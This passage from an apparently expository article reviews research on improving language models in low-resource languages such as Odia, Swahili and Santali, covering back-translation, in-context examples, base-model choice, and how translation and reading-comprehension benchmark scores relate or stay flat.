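The program does the same in the other direction, and regularly returns to the 1,000 human-translated pairs to keep the training stable. The correct answer is always human text, so the model's own mistakes appear only in the input. The study also tried the reverse, with human text as the input and the model's own translations as the correct answers. After three rounds, 99% of the model's translations into Odia contained no Odia script.

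The table compares back-translation with continual pretraining on the same text, using XCOMET scores on the FLORES devtest. "Sampled" and "beam" refer to how the intermediate translation in step 2 is produced. Sampling chooses each word with some randomness, while beam search keeps the five most promising partial translations and outputs the best one at the end.

| Training | Into Odia | From Odia | Into Swahili | From Swahili |
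|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs only | 30.6 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 56.9 |
| Continual pretraining, then the pairs | 37.2 | 51.1 | 38.4 | 63.9 |
| Back-translation, sampled | 39.0 | 38.9 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| Back-translation, beam | 44.4 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

With sampling, back-translation helped in one direction and slightly hurt in the other. The full study covered six languages (five low-resource ones and Hindi) and two base models. Translation out of English improved on every metric in 10 of the 12 combinations, but translation into English usually got worse. To train on writing English, the model has to start from Odia that it wrote itself. That Odia is poor, so the model learns to interpret bad Odia, which is of limited use for the real Odia in FLORES.

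Beam search produced better intermediate translations, which removed the loss for Odia and Swahili, the only languages on which the researchers tried it. The Swahili loss was doubtful anyway, because chrF++ had risen by 1.3 points while XCOMET had fallen by 0.7. For translation from English into Odia and Sanskrit, human judges agreed with the metrics. The study used only 3-billion-parameter models. It did not test them on SIB-200 or Belebele, so it gives no evidence on whether back-translation improves comprehension.

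### Teaching a language in the prompt

All these methods change the model. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, tried adding help to the prompt instead. They tested three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 20 languages, including Santali, Nko and Dzongkha. Before the SIB-200 sentence, the prompt included a similar sentence in the same language with its English translation but no topic label.

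This one example raised accuracy by an average of more than 22 points where a model had scored below 30%, but by less than 7 points where it had scored above 30%. The largest gain was 36 points, for Santali. Fine-tuning a small set of weights on labelled examples worked better for most languages but did little for Santali and Nko, whose scripts the tokenisers split almost entirely into bytes.

One example sentence probably didn't teach the models Santali. The example came from SIB-200's training set, and a program chose it because it shared words with the test sentence. Such a sentence will often have the same topic as the test sentence, and perhaps even come from the same article, so a model could get the right label from the example's English translation and ignore the Santali. Random examples often made accuracy worse, which fits this explanation.

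A glossary of the words in the sentence also helped on SIB-200 when the translations were good. On Belebele, which Li, Zhao and Scarton tested with one model in 11 languages, glossaries did not help. A translated passage helped, but less than similar examples had on SIB-200. The researchers suggest that comprehension needs more accurate word translations because it relies less on a few key words.

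### What larger general models have achieved

General progress in language models has raised these scores more than any of the special methods. On Belebele, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 35 points higher than Llama 2 did in 2023, though the prompts differed. Nobody outside Google had adapted Gemini to Luganda or Khmer, but Google's own work on it is not public, so some of the gain may come from deliberate work on particular languages.

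The choice of base model matters for small models too. Ji and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B both averaged about 54% on Belebele without adaptation, 14 points above the best EMMA-500 version based on Llama 3. A team that wants better reading comprehension may gain more by switching to a newer model than by training an old one further.

Progress has been slowest in languages with almost no text, such as Nuer and Kabiyé, which Gemini 2.5 Flash could hardly write. Newer models are better, and the problem may now affect fewer languages. But larger models still need text to learn from, and many languages have little left to collect.

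The amount of text still matters among well-supported languages. *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?* (Guo and Sasano, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in the 37 languages that each make up more than 0.1% of web pages in the Common Crawl archive. Belebele scores rose with a language's share of web pages, with correlations from 0.28 for Gemma 3 12B to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores were lower for languages whose grammar is less like English, with correlations from −0.41 to −0.60.

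The pattern was no weaker in larger models. For Qwen3, the correlation between a language's score and its share of web text was 0.46 at 8 billion parameters and 0.58 at 32 billion. But a correlation measures how closely scores follow the amount of text, not how far apart the scores are, so the larger model may well have had smaller gaps between languages.

### Do the three scores move together?

Languages with higher translation scores often have higher scores on other tests too. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a cheap translation test could replace other multilingual tests. The study ran 14 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on nine tests, including Belebele but not SIB-200, and had each model translate from English. For Microsoft's Phi-4, translation quality on FLORES, measured with SSA-COMET,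 had a correlation of 0.94 with Belebele accuracy across 115 languages.

BLEU scores on NTREX, a separate set of translated news, correlated with Belebele about as well as BLEU scores on FLORES did (0.86 to 0.89), so Belebele's reuse of FLORES passages doesn't seem to explain the close match. Correlations were weaker for MGSM, the set of mathematics problems (a median of 0.72), and for INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge (0.62). Some of the study's figures for other data are based on as few as three languages. Issaka and colleagues recommend translation as a first check on where a model is likely to fail, not as a replacement for other tests.

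It would be a mistake to conclude that training a model to translate will make it read better. The amount of text in a language affects both abilities, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose *x* stands for how much text the model has seen in a language, *u* for everything else that affects translation, and *v* for everything else that affects comprehension:

translation = *x* + *u*

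comprehension = *x* + *v*

If *x*, *u* and *v* are independent and the variance of *x* is ten times that of each of the others, the correlation between the two scores is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. Even with this high correlation, training that raises only *u*, for example by having the model practice producing translations, does not improve comprehension. A correlation across models would not show that improving translation improves comprehension either, because models with more parameters and training data tend to be better at both tasks.

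EMMA-500 comes closer to a direct test. Adding translated sentences to the training mix improved translation in both directions, but the Belebele score changed by only 0.1 points for Llama 3 and fell by 1.9 for Llama 3.1. The version with translations also trained for 60% longer, which should have helped it. Among models of similar size, one that translates better can even score lower on Belebele. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 17.5 chrF++ translating out of English and 54.1% on Belebele, while the Llama 3 version of EMMA-500 with translations scored 42.2 chrF++ and 39.8%.

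The scores also tend to rise at different stages of learning a language. In Kakugo, Maori scores rose 19 points on SIB-200 and 3.5 on Belebele, while Swahili scores rose 1 point on SIB-200 and 9 on Belebele. The student model was weak in Maori at first, so new vocabulary probably helped it mainly to identify topics. It could already recognize most of the topic words in Swahili, and further training improved its comprehension.

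### When a score stays flat

A flat score can mean that the model did not improve or that the test could not detect the improvement. A flat average over many languages can also mean that gains in some languages cancelled out losses in others, as happened with EMMA-500 on Belebele.

Tests are least sensitive near chance level. Suppose training doubles the share of Belebele answers that a model knows, from 5% to 10%. If it guesses the rest, its expected score rises from 28.8% to 32.5%. Without question-by-question results, the margin of error for the difference between the two scores is about 4 points, so the improvement could easily look like noise. In the Goldfish comparison, seven small models scored between 22.7% and 29.0% on Belebele but between 62.7% and 78.8% on grammar. The models clearly differed in what they knew, but Belebele was too hard to measure the difference.

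But the benchmark does not always explain flat Belebele scores. Kakugo raised them by almost ten points on average, starting from scores similar to those of Llama 3. Where EMMA-500's scores stayed flat or fell in better-resourced languages, the more likely reason is that its comprehension did not improve. In Northern Sotho and Mongolian, its comprehension may have improved more than the scores show, because scores in both languages started close to chance.

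The Odia results allow a similar check on FLORES. With sampled back-translation, translation into English improved by almost 10 points on text from the training collection but fell by 2 on FLORES. With beam search and the same training text, the FLORES score rose by 11 points. FLORES can therefore measure better translation from Odia, even if it contains unfamiliar kinds of text or flawed translations. The first model's score fell because it had mostly learned to translate one kind of text.

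Every method scores badly on many of the least-resourced languages, so there is no good score to compare a new result against. For a language like Jinghpaw, whose reference translations are also faulty, a flat or falling score is weak evidence that the training failed.
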